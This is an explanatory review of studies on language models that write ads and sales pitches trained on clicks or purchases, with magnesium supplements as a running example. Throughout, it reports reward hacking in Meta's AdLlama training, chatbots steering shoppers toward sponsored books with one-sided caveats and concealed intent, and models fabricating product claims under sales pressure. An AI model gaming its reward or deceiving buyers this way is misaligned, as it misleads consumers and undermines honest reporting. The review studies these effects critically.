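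A team at Yale used more than 23,000 of these headlines to study how a language model could learn to write better ones. Sudhir, one of the researchers, said in a 2026 talk that training a model on the winning headlines produced clickbait wording, which he called reward hacking. ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks "Why" Writes Better Headlines* gives "shocking" and "unbelievable" as examples of words such models overuse. This suggests sensational wording was more common in winning headlines than losing ones, although a model can also exaggerate a small difference in its training data.

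Other research has mixed results. *Examining the Role of Clickbait Headlines to Engage Readers* (2019) cites a 2017 study by Rony, Hassan and Yousuf in which clickbait headlines drew more engagement than ordinary ones on topics including politics and sports. In experiments in the Engaging News Project's *Clickbait Headlines*, headlines phrased as questions drew the most negative reactions, but headlines that hinted at something in the article without revealing it did no worse than traditional ones. Clickbait is therefore too broad a category to have a single *w*.

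A sensational headline also isn't necessarily false. "You won't believe what this mineral does" makes no checkable claim. Readers may be more careful when buying a supplement than when clicking on a headline, because they risk money and possibly their health rather than a minute of their time. The headline studies make it plausible that exaggeration raises click-through rates for health ads, but they provide little evidence about its effect on purchases.

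### How persuasive machine-written ads are

Selection also requires ads that vary in how well they perform, and language models must write ads good enough for companies to use. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared machine-written and human-written ads for a fictional phone in two studies. For an online survey of 400 people, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote one-line ads aimed at people who were open to new experiences or prone to anxiety. When participants saw two machine-written and two human-written ads side by side, they chose a machine-written one 51.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

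In a newer survey, 800 people each saw one human-made ad and one AI-made ad, both with text and pictures and built on the same principle of persuasion. Overall, 59.1% preferred the AI-made ad. That share was highest for appeals to authority (63.0%) and popularity (62.5%), and lower for rational arguments (59.5%). For scarcity messages such as "limited time only", it was 51.5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from an even split. Participants' comments suggested that they distrusted urgency from any source.

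In a supplement ad, appeals to authority and popularity would be lines such as "recommended by sleep doctors" or "trusted by millions", which are factual claims that need evidence. The survey measured only whether people liked the ads. A researcher picked one AI-made ad for each principle, so the survey tested only four pairs, and the pictures may have mattered more than the words. Among participants who correctly identified the AI-made ad, preferences split almost evenly.

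People's stated preferences can be a poor guide to what they do when an ad appears in their feed. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues tested this on Meta's platforms in the UK for their 2026 conference paper *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* They had three language models write ads for a newspaper travel article, tailored to women, men, young adults or people aged 55 and over. For each group they ran five versions for three days: an image with no text, a general ad, and three tailored ads. In the tailored ads, they adapted the tone to the group, introduced themes the group was thought to like, or emphasised suitable parts of the article.

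Tailoring did not reliably raise engagement, which included likes, comments and shares. Among older adults, the ad with an adapted tone drew engagement from 14% of the people it reached, compared with 19% for the general ad. But when El Fraihi and colleagues surveyed 200 people from each group, older adults most often picked the ad with the adapted tone as the one their peers would like. Men, women and young adults preferred the general ad in the survey, but it did no better than the others on Meta. An advertiser who chose ads by survey would therefore have made different choices from one who chose by engagement.

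The test was too small to rule out modest effects. With around 600 people seeing each version in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 7 percentage points, on a typical rate of 22%. At that rate, the 10% advantage used as an example earlier would be a difference of about 2 points. Meta also splits the audience between versions and then, within each part, shows the ad to the people it expects to respond, so the people who see each version aren't chosen at random.

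The wording of an ad can therefore change who sees it. In a further experiment without any targeting, the audience for an image alone was 63% male, and adding text written for women cut that to 54%. In two of three versions, text aimed at older adults reduced their share of the audience from 14% to about 8%. If an ad promising to end insomnia gets more clicks than a truthful one, part of its advantage may come from Meta showing it to people who sleep badly. That makes *w* hard to measure from an advertiser's own figures, but the advertiser will choose the ad with more clicks regardless of the reason.

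Tailored ads also tended to cost less per engagement, though people did not engage with them more often. A company that optimized its ads for cost might therefore favour wording that suits Meta's delivery system more than it suits readers.

Researchers have found larger effects in other settings where they measured real behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Debating and fundraising differ from selling supplements, but the result is strong evidence that machine-written persuasion also works outside surveys.

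### The sponsored-book experiment

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how models persuade shoppers. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, and told them they would receive it afterwards. The software secretly selected a random fifth of the displayed books to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

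Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five conditions. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last column of the table gives detection accuracy, which is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

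| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change the share who picked one, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. The labels and the warning did not significantly reduce it. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent did reduce the share, though it remained well above the level for neutral descriptions. The five models performed similarly.

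Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions, so people steered by a chatbot valued their choice about as much as others did. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books had been sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. However, since most participants in every condition preferred the dollar, many evidently did not care much which book they had chosen, and they might be harder to steer when spending their own money.

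Salvi and colleagues also examined how the chatbots persuaded people. They defined eleven tactics and had three language models check every book description for them, counting a tactic only if all three agreed. They compared sponsored books with the other books in the same conversation. When told to persuade without hiding it, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books. They linked the book to the reader's tastes 65 points more often and cited its popularity as a selling point 33 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

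Chatbots added caveats or warnings to the other books 55 points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often.

Outright fabrication was rare. Positive claims that the catalogue showed to be false, such as an inflated rating or an invented award, were only 3 points more common for sponsored books. But plausible claims about a book's reception or importance that were stated as fact and couldn't be verified from the catalogue were 43 points more common. The checkers had only the catalogue to go by, so some of these claims may also have been false. Requiring all three checkers to agree may also have missed some fabrications.

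Three tactics were significantly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. Adding caveats to the alternatives had the strongest association. According to the statistical model, people would be about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book if the chatbot added caveats to every alternative and no sponsored book than if it treated them alike. Giving the alternatives minimal descriptions came next, at 19 points, followed by personalization at 12. The chatbots adapted their tactics to each conversation, so these figures do not prove that the tactics caused the choices. Some readers may have been easier to persuade.

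### Misleading health copy without a false sentence

The same tactics would be more serious in an ad for a health product. Suppose researchers have run five trials of magnesium for sleep, and only the smallest found a benefit. An ad could accurately report that people in a clinical trial fell asleep faster on magnesium, and leave out the other four trials. A shopping chatbot could add that melatonin makes some people groggy and that sleep therapy takes weeks, without mentioning any drawbacks of magnesium capsules. Each sentence might be true, but a reader would believe that the capsules are proven to work and are better than the alternatives. The FTC judges an ad by the overall impression it gives, so the omissions could make it deceptive.

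The unverifiable claims would matter even more in a health ad. A chatbot does little harm by calling a novel "widely praised" without evidence, but "widely recommended by sleep specialists" in a supplement ad implies that the product works, so the advertiser needs evidence for it. By that standard, the 43-point difference in unverifiable claims is more relevant than the 3-point difference in fabrication.

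The sponsored-book experiment does not show how often models would do this for health products. Models may be more cautious about medical claims than about novels. But most of the sponsored books came from lists of readers' favourites, so they had real merits to praise. A supplement that doesn't work has fewer, so a model promoting one might fabricate more.

Salvi and colleagues told their models to persuade but did not train them on the results, so the experiment shows the effect of prompting without selection by sales. It still gives some idea of what such selection might favour. Neither fabrication nor unverifiable claims had a significant link with people's choices, though fabrication was too rare for a precise estimate. If adding caveats about rival books and describing them thinly did cause people to choose sponsored books, tuning a chatbot on sales would encourage those tactics first.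 The chatbot's advice could then become more misleading while a fact-checker looking for false sentences found no change.

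## Ad-writing models trained on clicks in commercial use

Several large advertising platforms now train their ad-writing models on records of what people clicked. The best-documented of these models is AdLlama, which Meta tested on Facebook in 2024. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe its training and the test in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. Companies have published far more about how these models affect clicks than about whether the ads' claims are true.

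### How Meta trained AdLlama

AdLlama works inside Text Generation, a tool in Meta's software for advertisers. An advertiser types in an ad, and the tool suggests other versions. The advertiser can edit them, ignore them or select up to five versions to run, and Meta's delivery system then favours the ones that perform best.

The tool launched in November 2023 with a model trained to imitate rewritten ads. The rewrites followed instructions such as "make actionable", "empathize" and "pose as a question". A larger language model wrote the first set, and Meta later added some written by human contractors. Jiang and colleagues note, without giving figures, that the machine-written examples were more creative but contained more fabrications.

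To train a model to maximize clicks, Meta first needed a reward model. Many advertisers had already tested several handwritten texts with the same image, title and target audience. A difference in click-through rate (CTR) between two of these ads therefore had to come from the text, from chance, or from Meta's system showing them to different people. Meta collected about 7 million pairs of English texts, each with at least 2,000 showings. The reward model gives every text a score *r* and predicts that text A will have a higher CTR than text B with probability

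1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the pairs as well as possible. The reward model picked the text with the higher CTR in about 57% of pairs not used in training, compared with 50% expected by chance.

That is better than it sounds, because chance decides many of the pairs. With 2,000 showings each, a text with a true CTR of 3.3% would beat one with 3.0% only about 71% of the time, so even a perfect judge would often seem wrong. A small edge can also have a large effect once a model trains on it. Suppose misleading texts beat truthful ones in 55% of pairs and the reward model learns exactly that. The gap in scores is then about 0.2. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the formula for training with a drift penalty implies that the share of misleading ads would rise from 5% to 28% at the optimum. Jiang and colleagues do not report the β they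 used.

Meta then used reinforcement learning to adjust the ad-writing model. If *x* is the advertiser's original text and *y* the new version, the training tries to maximize the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL divergence − α × length(*y*).

The middle term penalizes drift from the imitation model. The last term, weighted by α, discourages long ads because the model otherwise tended to write too much. No term rewards accuracy. The length penalty might slightly discourage it, since an accurate health claim often needs extra words such as "in people with low magnesium".

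As training continued, the reward score kept rising but the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues identify this as reward hacking. To deal with it, they chose among saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, instead of taking the one with the highest score. They based the choice on a small number of human preference judgments and another reward model trained on different data.

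The extra reward model can expose mistakes specific to the original, which it is unlikely to share. Because it was also trained on clicks, it would not expose a false claim that attracts them. The human judges could object to such a claim only if they knew the evidence behind the product.

### The test on Facebook

In a ten-week trial from February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the latest imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Those with AdLlama had a click-through rate of roughly 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the others, a relative difference of 6.7%. This estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%.

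The advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, but not more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. The extra variations also gave Meta's delivery system more versions of each ad to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from that choice and not from better wording. In practice an ad is selected twice, first when the model is trained on what gets clicks and again when the delivery system picks the best performers among the model's suggestions.

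Jiang and colleagues did not report whether AdLlama's ads were true or whether they promised more than the advertisers' original texts. The factors they say future versions should consider include creativity, the advertiser's instructions and the variety of ads on the platform, but not accuracy.

The sample included 1,494 advertisers in healthcare, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, about 4% of the total. Some supplement sellers may be in other categories, such as retail or consumer packaged goods. Jiang and colleagues report no separate result for health advertisers, and the group is probably too small to produce a useful one. If results varied as much within this group as among the other advertisers, the standard error would be about 14 percentage points, twice the overall effect.

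Advertisers had to approve every AdLlama text before it could run. A careful company would reject "ends insomnia in seven nights", but others might use it. Jiang and colleagues propose that a future reward model could also account for how likely advertisers are to select a text. The model would then be trained on sellers' preferences as well as readers' clicks, which would reduce false claims only if most sellers avoid them.

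AdLlama learned from a single batch of past ads, all written by people, so it could pick up claims advertisers were already making on Facebook, true or false. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of the model's own ads back into its training to find new styles that work. Doing this repeatedly would be closer to the compounding selection described earlier.

### Clicks in place of sales

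Meta ultimately wanted purchases, but these were too rare to provide a reliable signal, so Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a substitute. In the magnesium example, the insomnia ad did better on clicks but worse on purchases, so training on clicks rather than purchases can change which claim a model learns to make.

Some systems do take sales into account. Baidu's *RELATE* (2026) includes conversions in its reward. In *Applying Large Language Models to Sponsored Search Advertising*, Reisenbichler, Reutterer and Schweidel (2026) tested search ads for an IT company and a business school. They steered a language model with keywords from landing pages and top search results, and scored its drafts. The resulting ads were shown more often and drew more clicks and conversions than ads by human writers, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, although more heavily optimized text could raise the cost per click.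 These results may not carry over to health products, because buyers of software or a degree can check more of what an ad promises than buyers of a sleep supplement can.

The closest evidence on health comes from an older Microsoft project, *Algorithmic Copywriting* (Youngmann, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, 2019), which used 114,000 health-related ads and their click-through rates to train a model that rewrites ads to attract more clicks. The researchers wanted to help health authorities promote things like vaccination, but their data also included commercial ads, such as one for ordering contraceptives online. The rewritten ads drew 32% more clicks on average than the human-written originals. They were more positive and exciting, contained more calls to action and appealed more strongly to readers' desires.

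An ad can have all of those features without being false. "Sleep beautifully tonight, order now", for example, makes only a vague claim. But the easiest way to make a health ad more exciting may be to promise a bigger benefit, and an advertiser who looked only at the 32% could not tell whether it came from those features or from a bigger promise.

### Systems at Alibaba, Amazon, JD.com and Baidu

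Four other companies have described systems that differ in how they use clicks and check claims. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write product titles for Alibaba's shopping sites (*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*). Amazon's system writes search ads that lead to a shopping site (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*). *Design Your Ad* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator from JD.com, a Chinese retailer, that tailors pictures and text to each shopper. The most recent system is Baidu's INTERACTOR, which writes the descriptions under search ads. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system has been running since late May 2026 and serves more than 140,000 advertisers.

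| System | Use of clicks | Check on claims | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Chen and colleagues) | Trains on titles that beat human-written ones in live tests | Prompt forbids invented details | CTR up 1.11% |
| Amazon (Liu and colleagues) | No training on clicks; staff revise the system after live tests | Human reviewers can reject an ad for "over claim" | Clicks up 8% on mobile and 9% on desktop |
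| JD.com (Xu and colleagues) | Trains on the ads each shopper clicked | Human reviewers compare a sample with the seller's list of selling points | 98.2% of sampled texts acceptable |
| Baidu (Wei and colleagues) | Predicted CTR is part of the reward | A language model compares each text with the landing page; extra rules cover health | Ad revenue up 0.74% |

### Instructions not to invent

Alibaba's method depends most directly on live results. Chen and colleagues generated five titles for each of 200,000 products and ran them against the existing human-written titles for two weeks. When a machine-written title had a higher click-through rate than the human-written one, they paired the two and trained the model to favour the winner. Pairs counted for more if the gain was larger or recurred in a duplicate test. Any false claim that raised clicks by an unusually large amount would therefore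 have had an outsized influence on the model.

In a later live test, the trained model's titles beat human-written ones for 60.2% of products. Titles from a model given only a simple prompt did so for 41%.

The only safeguard Chen and colleagues describe is an instruction in the prompt not to fabricate details, such as prices or endorsements, that are missing from the product information. They do not report how often the model followed this instruction.

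Their published examples are mixed. One of the titles they gave the model to imitate, for a back-support belt, opens with "Say Goodbye to Back Pain", and the accompanying advice is to start with the buyer's problem. But for a heated knee massager, the human-written title called the product therapeutic and promised "Targeted Joint Care", while the trained model wrote "Finally Found an Efficient Heated Knee Wrap!" The new title makes fewer medical claims, though it is misleading because it sounds like a satisfied customer. Two examples can't establish a trend, but they do show that training on clicks doesn't always lead to bigger health promises.

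### What human reviewers catch

Amazon's reviewers rejected 2.79% of the 150,000 ads they examined, which covered 10,000 search keywords. The reason for 13.92% of the rejections (about 580 ads, or 0.4% of the total) was "over claim", which means exaggerating a product's features or benefits beyond what is reasonable or substantiated.

The true figure may be higher. When Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample, they found mistakes in 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections. If those rates hold for all the ads, reviewers wrongly accepted about 2.9% of them and rightly rejected only 2.0%, so they missed more bad ads than they caught.

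The rate of exaggeration also depended on the information the model received. In an earlier round of about 3,000 keywords, the system often retrieved the wrong products as background for an ad. Reviewers noted over-claiming for 9% of those keywords but usually accepted the ads.

Amazon's reviewers worked from marketing guidelines, and health claims can be hard to judge that way. A screenshot of their review tool shows copy for a supplement, Athletic Greens, that promises vitamins and minerals "for energy and health". A reviewer can confirm from a product page that the powder contains vitamins, but would need clinical trials to decide whether it gives people energy.

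To save money, Liu and colleagues also built an automated reviewer from a language model and some fixed rules. It agreed with people on nearly 90% of the ads, but high agreement was easy to reach because people accepted almost all of them. The automated reviewer accepted about 55% of the ads that people rejected. It scored ads mainly on relevance and on whether they were too specific, and a later version of its prompt added a separate score for exaggeration.

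JD.com gives its model less freedom to add claims of its own. The seller supplies a list of selling points, and the model's instructions allow it to use only words from that list. Xu and colleagues also removed training examples whose text did not follow from the seller's list. Reviewers then checked ads for 500 products and rejected any text that was hard to read, added a selling point or exaggerated one. In one rejected ad, for a sealant, the model had changed "Resists Discoloration" to "Permanently Resists Discoloration".

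The 98.2% pass rate is close to those of three general-purpose language models without this training, which ranged from 97.0% to 99.6%. With these constraints in place, learning from clicked ads did not noticeably increase invention or exaggeration. But the check covered ads for a general audience. For the personalized ads, Xu and colleagues measured only how closely they resembled what each shopper had clicked.

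Clicks can still influence which of a seller's claims the model uses. If the magnesium seller lists both "200 mg" and "ends insomnia", a personalized system can show "ends insomnia" to people who respond to it, without adding any words of its own. *HLLM-Creator* (2025) describes a system that chooses between selling points in this way for search ads on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. For users who care about quality of life, it selects selling points such as "health" and drops others such as "cost-effectiveness".

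### Rewarding agreement with the landing page

Baidu's system provides the most useful numbers because its reward combines clicks with a check on claims. INTERACTOR drafts a description, and a separate language model checks every function, effect, price and brand in it against the advertiser's landing page. If anything lacks support, the checker outputs an explanation of the problem and INTERACTOR rewrites the description. In one example, INTERACTOR replaced an unsupported claim of "free shipping" with door-to-door delivery, which the landing page mentioned.

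If the published weights follow the order in which Wei and colleagues list the rewards, including useful background knowledge has a weight of 1, passing the landing-page check 2 and predicted CTR 5. Predicted CTR doesn't dominate the total despite its larger weight, because it is a fraction that averages about 0.12, while the other two scores are either 0 or 1. An unsupported claim that doubled the predicted CTR would add 0.6 points but lose 2 if the checker caught it, so it would raise the expected reward only if the checker missed it more than 70% of the time. The checker agreed with human annotators on just over 80% of 200 sampled examples.

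Wei and colleagues compared INTERACTOR with other approaches on the same task, using another language model as the judge.

| Approach | Descriptions fully supported by the landing page | Predicted CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted with rules and examples | 56.4% | 7.1% |
| Alibaba's method | 63.4% | 7.8% |
| Baidu's previous system | 72.6% | 12.3% |
| INTERACTOR, next-to-last step | 79.8% | 12.5% |
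| INTERACTOR, final version | 87.2% | 12.4% |

The model with no click training was the least faithful to the landing page, so the table shows no sign that training on clicks makes unsupported claims more common. This is weak evidence against the idea, though, because the approaches differ in several ways besides their use of clicks, and both Baidu systems were rewarded for faithfulness under the same rules that the judge applied. A proper test would train Baidu's model on predicted clicks alone and check whether its faithfulness fell, but Wei and colleagues do not report one.

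The last two rows allow a rough estimate of how much unsupported claims raise predicted CTR. The share of descriptions with unsupported content fell from 20.2% to 12.8%, while predicted CTR fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Wei and colleagues explain that the earlier draft may contain attractive but unsupported claims, which the final step removes. If nothing else changed, unsupported descriptions would have a predicted CTR about 1.1 times that of supported ones (1.0 to 1.2, given rounding in the published figures). The final step also adds background knowledge, which may attract clicks and so hide part of the loss. Still, the estimate suggests that in ordinary search ads a company can remove many unsupported claims and lose few clicks.

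For health ads, the judge found 85.9% of INTERACTOR's descriptions fully supported, compared with 92.3% for financial services. A separate screening process deletes 4.3% of the health descriptions before they can run. Its rules prohibit claims about treatment, diagnosis or medication "without sufficient evidence", but Wei and colleagues do not say what evidence is sufficient. In a test on more than 10,000 descriptions that people had labelled unsuitable, the process removed them all.

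About 14% of health descriptions failed the landing-page check, but the screening deleted far fewer. Some of the failures may be harmless, since the judge rejects any detail without an equivalent on the landing page. Others may be unsupported health claims that reached the public.

The checker's instructions forbid it to use outside knowledge, so it misses false claims that the landing page makes, although the screening rules might catch some. The reward for background knowledge creates a subtler problem. INTERACTOR takes this knowledge from the top result of a web search, and the reward explicitly favours facts about how things work and what they are good for. In an ad for magnesium capsules, the system could truthfully write that magnesium plays a part in regulating sleep, then list the dose and price from the landing page. Many readers would conclude that the capsules will help them sleep,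 although neither the web page nor the landing page made that claim.

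## Experiments in simulated markets

None of these companies has published how often the same model misleads buyers before and after it learns from their choices, which is the comparison that would best answer the question. Researchers have made that comparison in simulated markets, where language models play the customers and choose between sales texts, so the experiments deceive no real people. The most direct test so far is *Moloch's Bargain* by El and Zou (2025). Its products are all electronics, so it bears on health claims only by analogy.

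### How El and Zou trained models to sell

El and Zou used two small open models with 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked each model to write one-paragraph sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions. They instructed the models to encourage customers to buy while staying true to the description.

The model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 training products. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played twenty simulated buyers, each based on a character from a dataset of fictional people, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each buyer read both pitches and picked the product they would buy.

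El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing pitch and trains the model to imitate the pitch most buyers chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each buyer thought of the two pitches, so that it can learn from the buyers' comments which parts of a pitch worked. Finally, El and Zou had each trained model compete against its untrained version on another 1,024 products.

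This amounts to one round of choosing the better of two drafts, so selection can have only a limited effect. Suppose 2% of drafts misrepresent the product. If those drafts beat truthful ones 55% of the time, about 2.2% of the winning pitches would misrepresent it. Even if they won every time, the share would be only about 4%. An advertiser who repeats the cycle for months could raise it much more.

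### What counted as misrepresentation

El and Zou counted misleading pitches by having GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, check each one. Their main example is a case for a Garmin Fenix 5X watch. The untrained model's pitch does not mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch refers to "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it mentions "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentions silicone.

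The silicone claim is made up, but it could still be true, and the seller could check by looking at the case. If a model added "clinically shown to improve sleep" to a supplement ad, the seller would have to look for trials.

GPT-4o may have missed many invented details like this because of how El and Zou worded the check. They asked whether the pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize conduct" that was probably unfair or deceptive, not whether each claim matched the product description. A pitch that invents a material does not recommend deceptive conduct, so GPT-4o had to read the question loosely to flag it.

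El and Zou tested the check on 20 pitches that they labelled by hand. GPT-4o caught eight of the ten misrepresentations and wrongly flagged none of the other ten pitches. Ten truthful pitches are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. Because GPT-4o flagged only 2.28% of the untrained Llama's pitches, that rate would mean more than 40% of those flags were wrong.

### The 6.3% and the 14.0%

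El and Zou report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, both in their paper's abstract and in the version listed by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The table gives the full sales results, including those from a second set of simulated buyers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The third column is the share of choices the trained model won against its untrained version.

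| Buyers and model | Training | Choices won | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional characters, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.08% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Fictional characters, Qwen | Text feedback | 50.52% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Fictional characters, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.26% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Fictional characters, Llama | Text feedback | 55.93% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
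| Demographic profiles, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 53.99% | 1.17% | 1.27% |
| Demographic profiles, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.75% | 1.17% | 1.23% |
| Demographic profiles, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 58.82% | 2.44% | 2.70% |
| Demographic profiles, Llama | Text feedback | 57.09% | 2.44% | 3.58% |

The 6.3% means that Llama won 56.26% of choices after rejection fine-tuning, 6.26 percentage points more than an even split. Total sales could not change, because every simulated buyer had to buy one of the two products.

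The 14.0% rise in Llama's misrepresentation rate came from text feedback, which gained it 5.93 points. Rejection fine-tuning gained it 6.26 points and raised the rate by 5.7%. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024.

A difference of three pitches could easily be chance. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 pitches from the untrained Llama, and 28, 26 and 26 from the Llama trained with text feedback. The whole rise therefore comes from the difference between 18 and 28. El and Zou would have needed roughly 36,000 pitches from each model to detect such a small change reliably.

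The counts for Qwen were more consistent. The check flagged 7 to 11 of the untrained model's pitches and 13 to 17 after rejection fine-tuning. Llama had the largest absolute rise, from 2.44% to 3.58% with the demographic buyers, or about 12 more pitches. But repeating the check shows only how consistently GPT-4o judges the pitches, not how much the results would change if El and Zou trained the models again or used different products.

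All eight misrepresentation rates rose after training, from an average of 1.7% to 2.1%, which is the best evidence that training had some effect. The eight results are not independent, though, because they share untrained models as baselines.

### Did the buyers' choices cause the rise?

If simulated buyers were rewarding false claims, larger increases in misrepresentation should tend to come with larger gains in sales. For Qwen, the larger increases came with the smaller changes in sales. With the fictional characters, its misrepresentation rate rose by 57% and 40% under the two methods, while its sales hardly changed. With the demographic buyers, misrepresentation rose by less than 9%, while sales rose by 4 to 8 points.

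That doesn't rule out selection by buyers, because misrepresentations were so rare that they could have won often without affecting total sales. But for selection alone to raise Qwen's rate from 0.91% to 1.43%, misrepresenting drafts would have had to beat the others nearly 80% of the time. Fine-tuning a model on its own pitches might also make it less likely to follow the instruction to stay true to the description, whichever pitches the developers use. Training another copy of the model on randomly chosen pitches would distinguish between the two explanations, but El and Zou report no such test.

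El and Zou's other experiments show that training for approval can also make a model more accurate. In one, they trained the same models to write social media posts about news articles, and counted posts with figures that were not in the article. Llama's posts won more likes from simulated users after training, but the share with invented figures fell from 7.8% to 6.6% under rejection fine-tuning and 5.5% under text feedback. Qwen's share rose from 1.7% to 4.0% under rejection fine-tuning and 4.8% under text feedback.

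### Would real buyers respond the same way?

El and Zou also tested the pitches on people. They showed participants two descriptions of each of 49 products, one from the untrained Llama and one from Llama after text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants favoured the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated buyers.

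El and Zou calculated that a split this uneven would arise by chance less than once in 6,000 tries. This overstates the certainty because they treated all 925 choices as independent, although 19 people judged each pair of texts and each person judged about 25 pairs.

Misrepresentation was probably not what people liked about the trained model's text. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained texts would have contained any. Misrepresentation probably doesn't explain most of the gain in simulated sales either. Even if every flagged pitch had won every choice, flagged pitches would account for at most 1.3 of the 5.93 points Llama gained. Unless the check missed a great many false claims, a seller could have discarded the flagged pitches and kept most of the extra sales.

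El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalize fabricated information, which could reduce the problem. The simulated buyers saw only the pitches and received no product, so they couldn't discover that a case advertised as silicone was made of something else and return it. This caveat is weaker for credence goods such as sleep supplements, whose quality is hard for buyers to judge even after use.

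Simulated buyers also differ from real ones in how readily they refuse. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in payment. Chen gave a language model the start of each conversation and had it write the customer's next message. For customers who eventually paid, the simulated replies showed about as much interest as the real ones. For those who did not, 13.5% of the simulated replies expressed resistance, compared with 25.1% of the real ones. Telling the model that it could be uninterested or impatient did not fix this, and it made the simulated replies for eventual buyers too reluctant.

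El and Zou's buyers had to choose one of two products and could not refuse both. Suppose an exaggerated pitch appeals to 6% of shoppers and puts off the other 94%, while a modest one appeals to 5% and puts nobody off. In a forced choice, most shoppers would want neither product but would pick the one with the modest pitch. In a real shop, they could leave without buying, and the exaggerated pitch would sell more, 6% against 5%. Forced choices can therefore overstate or understate the sales advantage of a misleading ad.

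No direct replication or detailed critique of the sales experiment appears to have been published. The closest parallel is *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), in which models bargained over goods such as rice and soap, each given the worst price it could accept. Another model, given both limits, rated their honesty. Training Qwen3-8B to maximize its profit from these deals got it better prices but made it less honest, and this held across several versions of the training. The result supports the idea that training on profit can reduce honesty. But bluffing about the lowest price one will take is an ordinary part of bargaining, and the lies were about the seller's own limits, not what the product does.

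### Competing sellers without any training

Models may also exaggerate without training if they have to compete. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built markets from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each seller was a language model that saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' current listings, then wrote its own listing. The researchers had every product's full record and counted an attribute the model added as fabricated only if it appeared nowhere in that record.

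Four models under pressure to win sales or match rivals fabricated 63% to 80% of the attributes they added, despite instructions to be honest. Rewording that instruction made little difference to the two open models. A warning that dishonesty would damage the seller's reputation reduced the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These rates are far higher than El and Zou's 1% to 4%, partly because Yang and colleagues checked individual attributes against a complete record, while El and Zou counted whole pitches using a loosely worded check. Fabrication was negligible when a seller's product differed from its rivals' and rose sharply when many sellers offered nearly the same thing. Competing supplements are often nearly identical. If twenty companies sell 200 mg magnesium capsules, a model has few true differences to write about.

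Inventing features also increased simulated sales. When Yang and colleagues showed models acting as buyers an honest listing and the same listing with invented features added, the buyers chose the one with invented features at least 80% of the time. In a choice between two listings, 80% corresponds to *w* = 4. But the listing with invented features was also longer, and the researchers report no test with extra features that were true, so the buyers may simply have preferred more features.

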